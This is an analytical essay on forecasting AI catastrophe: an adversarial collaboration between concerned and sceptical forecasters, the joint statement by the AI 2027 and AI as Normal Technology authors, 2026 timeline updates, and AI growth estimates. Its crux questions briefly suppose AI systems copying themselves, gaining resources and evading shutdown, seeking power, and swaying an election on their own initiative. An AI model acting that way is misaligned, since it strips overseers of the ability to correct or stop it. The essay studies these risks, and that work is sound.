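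Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. The calls, an online forum and the researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions meant to take about ten minutes each to forecast. They asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four other questions, three of which were reworked from the ten-minute set.

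For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen, P(C), and the chance of catastrophe if it did, P(U | C). The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if it did not. They could do this because a consistent forecaster's present belief, P(U), is the weighted average of the two:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

### Small changes of mind

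At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of catastrophe and the median sceptic 0.10%. Eight weeks later the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% only because the participant in the middle of the ranking lowered their estimate to 20%, explaining that people had recently taken the risk more seriously than expected. Two others also cited the response of governments and the public. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and many leading figures in AI signed a public statement about the risk in May. Most of the narrowing therefore came from the news rather than the sceptics' arguments.

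Participants in adversarial collaborations often change their minds only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. In this collaboration, 15 of the 22 participants revised their forecasts, mostly by small amounts.

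Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap. In a final survey, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists matched well. The researchers judged the match themselves, though, and some participants still felt the other group had misunderstood them.

### Scoring a crux

The researchers ranked questions with two measures. The first, value of information, is the measure of expected change in a forecaster's own view that McCaslin and colleagues also used. Its formula is

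VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The researchers chose logarithms because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The published figures use base-10 logarithms.

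In their example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and in that case her chance of catastrophe would rise to 28%. By the averaging rule, it would otherwise fall to 15.7%. The two KL terms are 0.00797 and 0.00266, so

VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045.

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice. Her question is worth 2.1% of that, so she expects the answer to remove 2.1% of her uncertainty. This percentage can be used to compare people with very different starting points. Asking whether AI-driven cyberattacks will become common and deadly is worth nothing to Eve, a sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, because she gives a 3% chance of catastrophe either way.

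Value of discrimination is how much the answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. Their disagreement is D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), where a and b are their probabilities of catastrophe, and

VOD = D now − [p × D if C happens + (1 − p) × D if it does not].

The weight p combines the two people's forecasts of the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they expect to disagree less once the answer is known, and a negative result means they expect to disagree more.

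### What each side wanted to know

For each group, the table ranks the questions due by 2030 that have the highest value of information. Each percentage is the group median of the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove. The last column sorts the questions into the three parts of a forecast and a fourth category I call "control", which covers whether AI systems would seek power and whether people would keep them in check.

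| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 2.43% | 0% | Mixed |
| Major powers formally at war for a year | 2.04% | 0% | Control |
| Experts agree on a solution, in principle, to aligning AI with human aims | 1.51% | 0.01% | Control |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | Timing |
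| Median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | Mixed |
| Superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% | Timing |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% | Control |
| A body including the US and China promotes AI safety standards | 0.71% | 0.03% | Control |
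| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.09% | 0.03% | Control |

Each group's best question is whether people like its own members will change their minds. The answer would be informative because trusted people would presumably have a reason for changing their minds, but it wouldn't reveal whether that reason was about timing, control or something else. The table therefore lists these questions as "mixed".

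None of the best questions is about adoption speed or the ceiling. Questions about the economy did badly. For example, the median person in each group would learn nothing about catastrophic risk from whether US growth averages at least 4% a year to 2030. Many saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and several noted that the US had grown that fast before. A question about the ceiling would be hard to settle by 2030.

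The concerned group's most informative question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. It had an information value of 8.9% for them, but it may not be resolved until 2070. The median concerned participant gave it a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight less likely and four neither. Some thought it would show that people can control powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI is on its way.

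One event on the list has already happened. Participants forecast whether by 2030 an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize problem. The median concerned participant gave it 10% and the median sceptic 20%. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Hilbert and the Millennium lists, in November 2026. The sceptics made the better forecast, although they were less worried about AI. The result should hardly change either group's view of the risk, judging by their own answers. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% if the event happened and about 24% if it did not, and the sceptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%.

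### One question, one percentage point

The question about AI evading shutdown did the most to bring the groups together. Its ten-minute or one-hour version was the most helpful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair with the median result, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
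|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The geometric mean of their odds gives the crux a 22.2% chance, so the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points.

The gap would therefore shrink by about one point, or 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues report a remaining gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. That percentage is correct for their logarithmic measure, but they appear to have also applied it to the gap in points. By either figure, the best short-term question would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

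If evaluators did find the abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would widen, because Yael's forecast would rise much more than Blake's. The expected narrowing comes entirely from the other case, in which AI goes years without showing the abilities and Yael worries less. It also depends on whose probability of finding the abilities one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the average gap afterwards is 22.7 points, the same as now, and with Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. This follows from the averaging rule. People cannot expect, on average, to change their own minds in a particular direction, so two people can expect an event to reduce the average gap between them in points only if they disagree about how likely it is.

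The question is a better test of the two groups' near-term forecasts, though a group that is right about 2030 could still be wrong about 2100. The median concerned participant gave evaluators a 25% chance of finding these abilities by the end of 2030, and the median sceptic gave 1%. A yes would favour the concerned group by 25 to 1, and a no would favour the sceptics by 1.3 to 1. On average, the answer would remove about 11% of a neutral observer's uncertainty about which group's figure to trust, roughly ten times as much as the olympiad bet.

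The concerned participants thought the abilities were more likely to appear than the sceptics did. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' value of information using the concerned group's probability, the median rose about 120-fold, and the question moved from eighth to second in the sceptics' ranking.

Other questions would push the groups apart. If the five alignment researchers did not become less worried, one concerned participant's forecast would rise from 30% to about 34%, while a sceptic's forecast of one in a billion would not change. Participants were not asked how they would react to several events together. Since the events are probably correlated, adding up the small reductions in disagreement from each question would not show how much all the questions together would reduce it.

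The Institute has also looked for better questions using what it calls conditional trees. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to build branching diagrams in which later questions assume answers to earlier ones. They collected 75 questions this way, and those due by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But even the best of them, the one about frozen assets, was worth only about 3.6%, so a failure to think of questions does not seem to explain the adversarial collaboration's modest results.

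### The next thousand years

Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. Powerful AI was defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains. The groups disagreed about what would happen after it arrived.

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period, including extinction, AI halving the world's population, and AI bringing average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The groups' medians were much closer on this question.

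| Forecast | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 points |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 points |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

The bottom row has a wider list of outcomes and a longer period than the top row. Widening the list reduces the ratio but increases the gap in points, and extending the period reduces both. On the study's measure, D, the disagreement between the medians falls from 0.46 to 0.22 when the list widens, then to 0.02 when the period also lengthens. Each change accounts for about half of that fall, so the dispute was partly about timing and partly about what counts as a disaster.

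The groups agreed about powerful AI by 2100, so their disagreement about timing is over when AI becomes dangerous. The concerned participants put nearly all of their probability before 2100. The median sceptic gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that. These add up to more than the sceptics' 30% because medians of separate answers need not add up. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450 and three sceptics said it would never happen.

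The sceptics expected such a long delay partly because of their views on adoption speed and the ceiling. They predicted slow progress in robots and a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but not be widely deployed, for example because it cost too much or governments had agreed to hold it back. The median in the concerned group was 4%. One concerned participant later said the sceptics' most helpful point was about the delay in building AI into the economy. Adoption speed was therefore part of the long-term disagreement, even though no short-term question about it was a useful crux.

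The agreement over a thousand years is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Nobody will be able to check the forecasts, and over a long enough period most people will give some kind of disaster a substantial chance. The groups may also have reached similar totals for different reasons, like the economists who accepted a 2% discount rate. A narrower question also suggests that they still disagree about severity. Asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic 1%, so the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

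Definitions were a problem here too. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that really served their interests, or if they gradually turned themselves into AI. Depending on how they define displacement, two people with the same expectations could give dates for it that are centuries apart.

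### Different standards of proof

Rosenberg and colleagues think that some of the disagreement goes beyond AI. Both groups agree that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics think it is extraordinary to claim that something will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants think it is extraordinary to claim that people will stay safe alongside something much more intelligent, because many large mammals died out after humans arrived on their continents.

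The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps and wanted to see real demonstrations of danger. This helps explain why the question about evading shutdown was the best shared crux. That question is about demonstrating something the concerned participants already expect on theoretical grounds, and the sceptics would accept such a demonstration.

Teshi, a concerned participant, described a related difference. Sceptics tend to list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply their probabilities and get a small chance of extinction. Concerned people tend to list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, multiply those probabilities and get a small chance of survival. If each list has four independent steps with even odds, the sceptic gets a 6% chance of extinction and the concerned person gets 94%. The six-step forecast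 about office work showed how fragile such multiplied probabilities are, and in this example the choice of list determines the answer before anyone has looked at the evidence.

Cruxes may not be the best way to find this kind of difference. *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that discusses the study, points out that people often disagree because they see the world differently. It suggests borrowing the structure of another person's model and filling it in with one's own probabilities. If a sceptic filled in Teshi's list of things that must go right and still got a low chance of extinction, the two would disagree about how likely the steps are. If the sceptic got a much higher chance than before, the difference would come from how the question was divided up.

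### Can people forecast conditionally?

The rankings rest on conditional forecasts. There is little evidence that people make these well, and the study itself gives reasons to doubt it. Researchers asked twice how likely a catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Among the concerned participants, the median answer was 37% after ten minutes on the question, well above their usual forecast, and 17% after an hour on a clarified version, below their usual forecast. Individual answers to the clarified version ranged from 6% to 90%.

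Concerned participants also often predicted that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because governments and the public were paying more attention. The researchers discarded thirteen answers, about 2% of the total, as logically inconsistent. For example, a 20% chance of a crux and a 10% chance of catastrophe if that crux occurs imply at least a 2% chance of catastrophe, which contradicts an overall forecast of 1%.

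People may also picture different events when they read the same words. When asked to suppose that an AI has resisted being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a laboratory result that only technically counts as resistance. Their answers would then differ even if they would react the same way to the same event.

A conditional forecast gives the chance of catastrophe in worlds where an event happens. Even an accurate one may not answer the causal question that a government cares about, which is how the event itself changes that chance. Most participants seem to have answered conditionally, taking into account everything they would learn about the world from the event.

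An invented example shows how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose there is an even chance that AI looks alarming by 2030. In alarming worlds the risk of catastrophe is 30% without strict regulation and 24% with it, and in calm worlds it is 5% and 4%. Regulation therefore cuts the risk by a fifth in both. But governments are much likelier to regulate when they are alarmed, say 80% of the time against 10% in calm worlds. The risk given regulation is then

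(0.5 × 0.8 × 24% + 0.5 × 0.1 × 4%) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 22%,

and the same calculation gives about 10% without it. Someone who read these figures as causes would conclude that regulation more than doubles the risk.

### Asking AI systems instead

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began putting such questions to AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* is a public dashboard of their forecasts of the risk of catastrophes, including those from AI, biological threats and cyberattacks. Every week, several leading models each search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard also shows how these forecasts change if AI capabilities advance faster or slower than expected, much as the Institute's survey of economic forecasts does for GDP.

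This design separates estimates of timing from estimates of danger. If two models gave the same risk for fast progress but different overall risks, the difference would come from how likely they rated fast progress. AI models can also answer many more questions than people without getting tired, so the Institute can repeat the same questions each week and see when the answers change.

The Institute reports that the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. That does not show that they are good at conditional forecasts, which are harder to test and at which AI systems are much less proven. If progress turns out slow, nobody can check the forecasts for fast progress. A model could also produce plausible answers by adjusting its overall forecast up for fast progress and down for slow, without working out what would be different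 in each case. Several models may make the same mistake because they are trained on much of the same text, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

Some checks on AI models' forecasts don't depend on a catastrophe happening. The averaging rule applies to these forecasts too, so a model's risk estimates for fast, expected and slow progress, weighted by the chance of each, should average to its overall estimate. Researchers could also reword a question or give a model more time, and see whether its answer reverses as the concerned group's did. Passing these tests would show that a model is consistent, but not that it is accurate.

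The Institute presents the conditional forecasts as a way to study how capabilities and policy shape catastrophic risk. Conclusions about either need care, especially those about policy, because a world with slower progress might also have had less investment, a war or an earlier accident that frightened governments, and each of these affects the risk differently. The difference between the fast and slow forecasts therefore does not measure how much safer a deliberate slowdown would make the world. To estimate that, the models would need to forecast the effect of a particular policy while holding the reasons for adopting it fixed.

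## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025 two groups published rival accounts of AI's future, which became the two most widely discussed. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a scenario in which AI overtakes people at nearly everything within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025 members of both groups published eleven points on which they agreed. They chose the questions themselves, unlike the Forecasting Research Institute's participants.

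### Two accounts of how AI changes the world

*AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to write its code and then to do its research. Each generation of AI helps build the next one faster, and progress accelerates sharply once AI does all the research. Kokotajlo's group drew on past trends, war games and expert feedback, and expects superhuman AI to have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They don't think every detail is likely. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that there was perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of the AIs developing the goals they have in the story.

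Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. In adoption, people start using the products, for example to make simple apps. In diffusion, organisations, laws and habits change around the technology. These examples come from Narayanan's slides, which are also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, like the essay. Invention roughly corresponds to the question of when advanced AI arrives, and adoption and diffusion together to how fast it spreads. Innovation falls between them, because a model that does well in tests may still need years of work to become a useful product.

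Each stage is slowed by different things. AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis often fail in real hospitals, according to the magazine Prospect, and self-driving cars took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Other limits have little to do with the technology. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already sped up, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the rest.

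The two sides differ on all three parts of the forecast.

| | Kokotajlo's group | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Automated research probably brings AI that matches the best humans within ten years | Much later, because laboratories cannot build it without feedback from real use |
| Ceiling | Far above human ability | Most of today's cognitive tasks, with people still controlling AI and deciding how to use it |
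| Adoption speed | Gradual at first, then very fast | Decades |

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could go further than the word "normal" suggests. They compare the long-run outcome to the Industrial Revolution, after which machines did vastly more physical work than people but people still had jobs. AI could therefore end up doing nearly all of today's office tasks while office workers spend their time on new ones. Forecasters A and B, who expect AI to end up doing 90% and 30% of office work, would have to agree on whether those shares include the new tasks.

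### Eleven points and one definition

The joint statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it until it represented their views.

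Much of the joint statement depends on its definition of "strong AGI", summarised as "humans in the cloud". The term means AI systems that learn, adapt, generalise, act on their own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. These systems can do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

| Point | Basis of the agreement | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | Forecast | Kokotajlo's group expects it to stop being normal somewhat earlier |
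| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Definition | Whether a laboratory could build it |
| 3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Forecast | How closely test scores track real work |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | Forecast | How long the failures will last |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | A loose lower limit | How much more |
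| 6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI act on human values | Description of the present | Whether other controls would be enough |
| 7. Today's AI must not control critical systems | Policy | Whether later systems could |
| 8–10. Developers should be more open, governments should build expertise, and wider use of AI is generally good | Policy | Little |
| 11. A secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous | Policy | Whether self-improvement would lead to superintelligence |

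Point 2 follows almost directly from the definition. When earlier technologies automated a task, workers moved to other tasks, but a system that learns new work better than people do would take over those too. The definition was still useful, because Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the idea of AGI is so imprecise that people might not recognise it even after somebody built it. Once the term was defined, they accepted that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade.

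Point 1 is a concession by Kokotajlo's group. They accept that until strong AGI arrives, other steps will hold back research when AI speeds up one of them. If half of a project's time goes on writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster, the project still takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 55% of its former time, so it runs only about 1.8 times as fast. The group's own forecasts also changed. A month after the joint essay, their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their old model had, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

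Points 3 and 4 were new to people who had read only the two April publications. Both sides thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI could outscore the best humans on every benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 technical reports. Both also said they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. When AI 2027 appeared, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031, so even then none was as early as 2027. Part of the apparent dispute came from treating the year in the title as a central forecast.

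Kokotajlo's group barely accepted the 2029 date, and the two sides disagree about what happens after it. The group expects developers to fix the everyday failures, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Neither side had to change its forecasts to accept the policy points. The two groups made the same recommendations for different reasons, as economists and philosophers have on climate policy, and their agreement could end when conditions change. For example, both want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor trust controls outside the AI to manage the danger, while Kokotajlo's group expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

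### When capability and adoption become one question

Many people have looked for a position between the two accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor think one is hard to find, because the accounts rest on different ideas about what causes what, and mixing them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale.

Both sides would reject part of the forecast that AI will be able to do all office work by 2030 but firms will take until 2060 to use it that way. Kokotajlo's group would expect faster adoption. They would argue that an AI that could do all office work could also handle its own rollout, so the obstacles to adoption would shrink as capability grew. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the claim about capability, because they regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment and think developers can build it only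 through feedback from the real world. On their view, an AI that firms have barely used cannot yet do all office work, whatever it scores in tests.

An invented example puts numbers on Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Suppose laboratories can get AI to the point where it can do 30% of office work, and after that each extra 10 points of office work that AI actually does teach it enough to handle another 7:

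share AI can do = 30% + 0.7 × share AI does

Suppose also that AI does no office work at first and that firms close a tenth of the gap between the two shares each year. AI can then do half of all office work after about 11 years. If firms close a fifth of the gap each year, it takes between five and six years. In this scenario, forecasting the date of a capability requires first forecasting how quickly firms adopt the weaker versions.

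In AI 2027, the speed of adoption depends on how capable AI is. Suppose AI can already do all office work but does only half of it. If firms hand over a tenth of the remaining work each year, AI's share takes about 15 years to reach 90%. If AI runs its own rollout and firms hand over half of the remaining work each year, its share passes 90% in the third year. On this view, a forecaster can't estimate the speed of adoption without first saying how capable AI will be.

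Conditional forecasts, the usual way to separate questions that depend on one another, don't work here. Suppose both sides had to forecast what share of office work AI will do in 2035 if strong AGI exists in 2030. Kokotajlo's group would presumably say nearly all, because they expect strong AGI to spread fast. Narayanan and Kapoor might also say nearly all, because they think strong AGI could exist in 2030 only if firms had already been using AI very widely. The two sides would still disagree despite giving the same answer, because each would be imagining a different history leading up to 2030.

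Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty in one respect, since Yudkowsky already held a mixed view in 2021. He expected capability to jump in a laboratory while regulation kept the economy looking normal. This view is consistent because some obstacles don't depend on an AI's ability. For example, a law requiring a doctor's signature on a prescription restricts a brilliant AI as much as a mediocre one, at least until the law changes. A forecaster could therefore list the obstacles that a more capable AI would remove and those it would not, and judge the two groups separately.

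One reader of the joint essay challenged the claim that AI must learn through use, arguing that the world is already full of sensors, deployed AI systems and records of how people use them, so a need for feedback might not slow anything down. The reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought it extremely unlikely that AI could learn to book complicated trips from 10 examples rather than 10,000. This question resembles the video game test that Erdil accepted in 2023, and it is a better crux than the date of strong AGI because developers could test it in a laboratory. Evidence from self-driving cars favours Narayanan and Kapoor, while progress in mathematics, where AI did not need to learn from customers, favours the other side. Neither case shows how much feedback AI would need to learn ordinary office work.

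The dispute is easier to split when each part can be measured. The two sides roughly agree on timing if it means the date when AI matches experts on today's benchmarks. Both also accept that there is a gap between test scores and useful work, but they disagree about its size and about how quickly useful work changes the economy. Kokotajlo's group treats benchmarks of AI research tasks, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close that research is to being automated. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could be superhuman at fixing the software problems in one benchmark and still be unable to replace software engineers.

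Adoption is also hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had only about 200 million a year later. Counting users could therefore give a very different adoption speed from counting hours of use, even for the same product.

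Slow adoption of AI by firms is little reassurance about misuse such as cyberattacks. Kapoor and Narayanan explained in May 2026 that their argument for slow effects on jobs relies on the speed of diffusion, but their argument about attacks does not, because an attacker can use a dangerous capability without waiting for organisations to adapt. Their argument about attacks depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but rejects their view of the risks, which is consistent because the two arguments have different premises.

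### What each side has said about 2026

In February 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and put progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75% of the predicted pace, a year of the scenario would take sixteen months.

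A single figure for the pace hides differences between measures. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that the AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. The estimated speed-up of AI research was far behind, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. The AI Futures Project called public awareness of AI its biggest predictive error, although it doubted that its chosen survey was a good measure. It also counted its prediction that China would merge and prioritize its AI projects by mid-2026 as a miss.

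The August update also explains how the group now forecasts the automation of coding, using "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The group's simplest model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the point when a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts that point at about May 2028.

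The date depends heavily on the starting uplift, which is hard to measure. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo's lowest plausible figure, 1.04, comes from a METR study and would delay it to about April 2030. These two extremes are about two and a half years apart, although both use the same growth rate and target.

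The August update also changed what the group was forecasting. The group had not been clear whether its dates referred to when milestones would actually happen or when they could happen if nobody slowed AI down, and some members had been assuming the second. All its forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the timing forecast easier to interpret because it no longer depends on government intervention. Because of the earlier ambiguity, the medians in the joint essay may have mixed the two kinds of date.

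In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7, which matches 2^0.8. They say this is five months ahead of the scenario, whereas most measures were behind it in August. The most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

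METR's range for the total speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3, so by the same conversion AI's part could be from 1.2 to 2.4. The estimate covers one company, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted some of the material. Mowshowitz also reports that METR has so far found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. This goes against the assumption behind point 1 of the joint essay, that research would speed up before strong AGI but "not dramatically so".

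Narayanan and Kapoor did not change their main argument in 2026, but they were more explicit about what would undermine it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. He also argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In September 2025, the pair had written that self-improvement was not a crux for them, but conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened.

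In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing at each level of automation. Lifland and colleagues extended the trends and estimated that an AI that a company would prefer to all its human researchers would arrive in late 2027. Narayanan looked at the same chart and expected no sudden change even if AI did every task. He pointed to software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code but which still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, leaving people with the essential work in between, which is hard to specify.

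METR's estimate counts against part of this argument. Narayanan had stressed that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress, but progress at Anthropic did speed up, apparently because of AI. His broader claim is about the world outside the laboratory, which METR did not study. On 10 November, the day Lifland and colleagues published their update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people and organisations limit the speed of change more than capabilities do. They also announced STABL, a research organisation that will gather evidence on self-improvement, adoption and the bottlenecks between them.

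The joint statement's shared forecasts have held up less well than its policy points. Both sides agreed that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science on its own. If mathematics counts as science, that forecast looked wrong within about a year, since Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. People can agree and all be wrong, as with the guesses about car accidents in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment.

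Kokotajlo's group has also moved away from the 2029 date. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That is close to the joint essay's strong AGI, so the two sides now have the near-term disagreement that the workshop could not find. Narayanan and Kapoor have not given probabilities for their predictions. If a rival gave such AI no chance of arriving by then, its absence at the end of 2027 would favor the rival by a modest likelihood ratio of between 1.5 and 2.9. Its arrival would be strong evidence against the normal-technology view, although the joint essay also requires that companies deploy it. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause before then. If it does, the condition on their forecasts will not hold, and nobody will be able to score them.

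## Economic growth forecasts taken apart into their inputs

None of the eleven points in the joint statement puts a number on economic growth. Economists have published many, and they differ enormously. Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would add at most about 0.07 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), describe economies that end up growing by 18% a year. These annual figures differ about 250-fold. Shenk, in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), calls the difference 25-fold, but that figure divides Korinek and Suh's growth in one year by Acemoglu's total for ten.

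### Four numbers multiplied together

Acemoglu treats the economy as a long list of tasks and measures productivity as total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Under Hulten's theorem, a fall in the cost of one task raises TFP by roughly the percentage fall times the task's share of GDP. If processing invoices makes up 1% of GDP and becomes 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%.

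Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write Acemoglu's estimate as a product of four numbers:

gain over ten years = tasks exposed to AI × share of those profitable to hand over × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

Acemoglu estimates a total gain from AI of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. He gets this by estimating that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks and make them about 15% cheaper. One version of his paper's abstract gives a total of 0.66%, which implies a saving of about 14%. Acemoglu thinks even these totals may be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, lowers the total to 0.53%.

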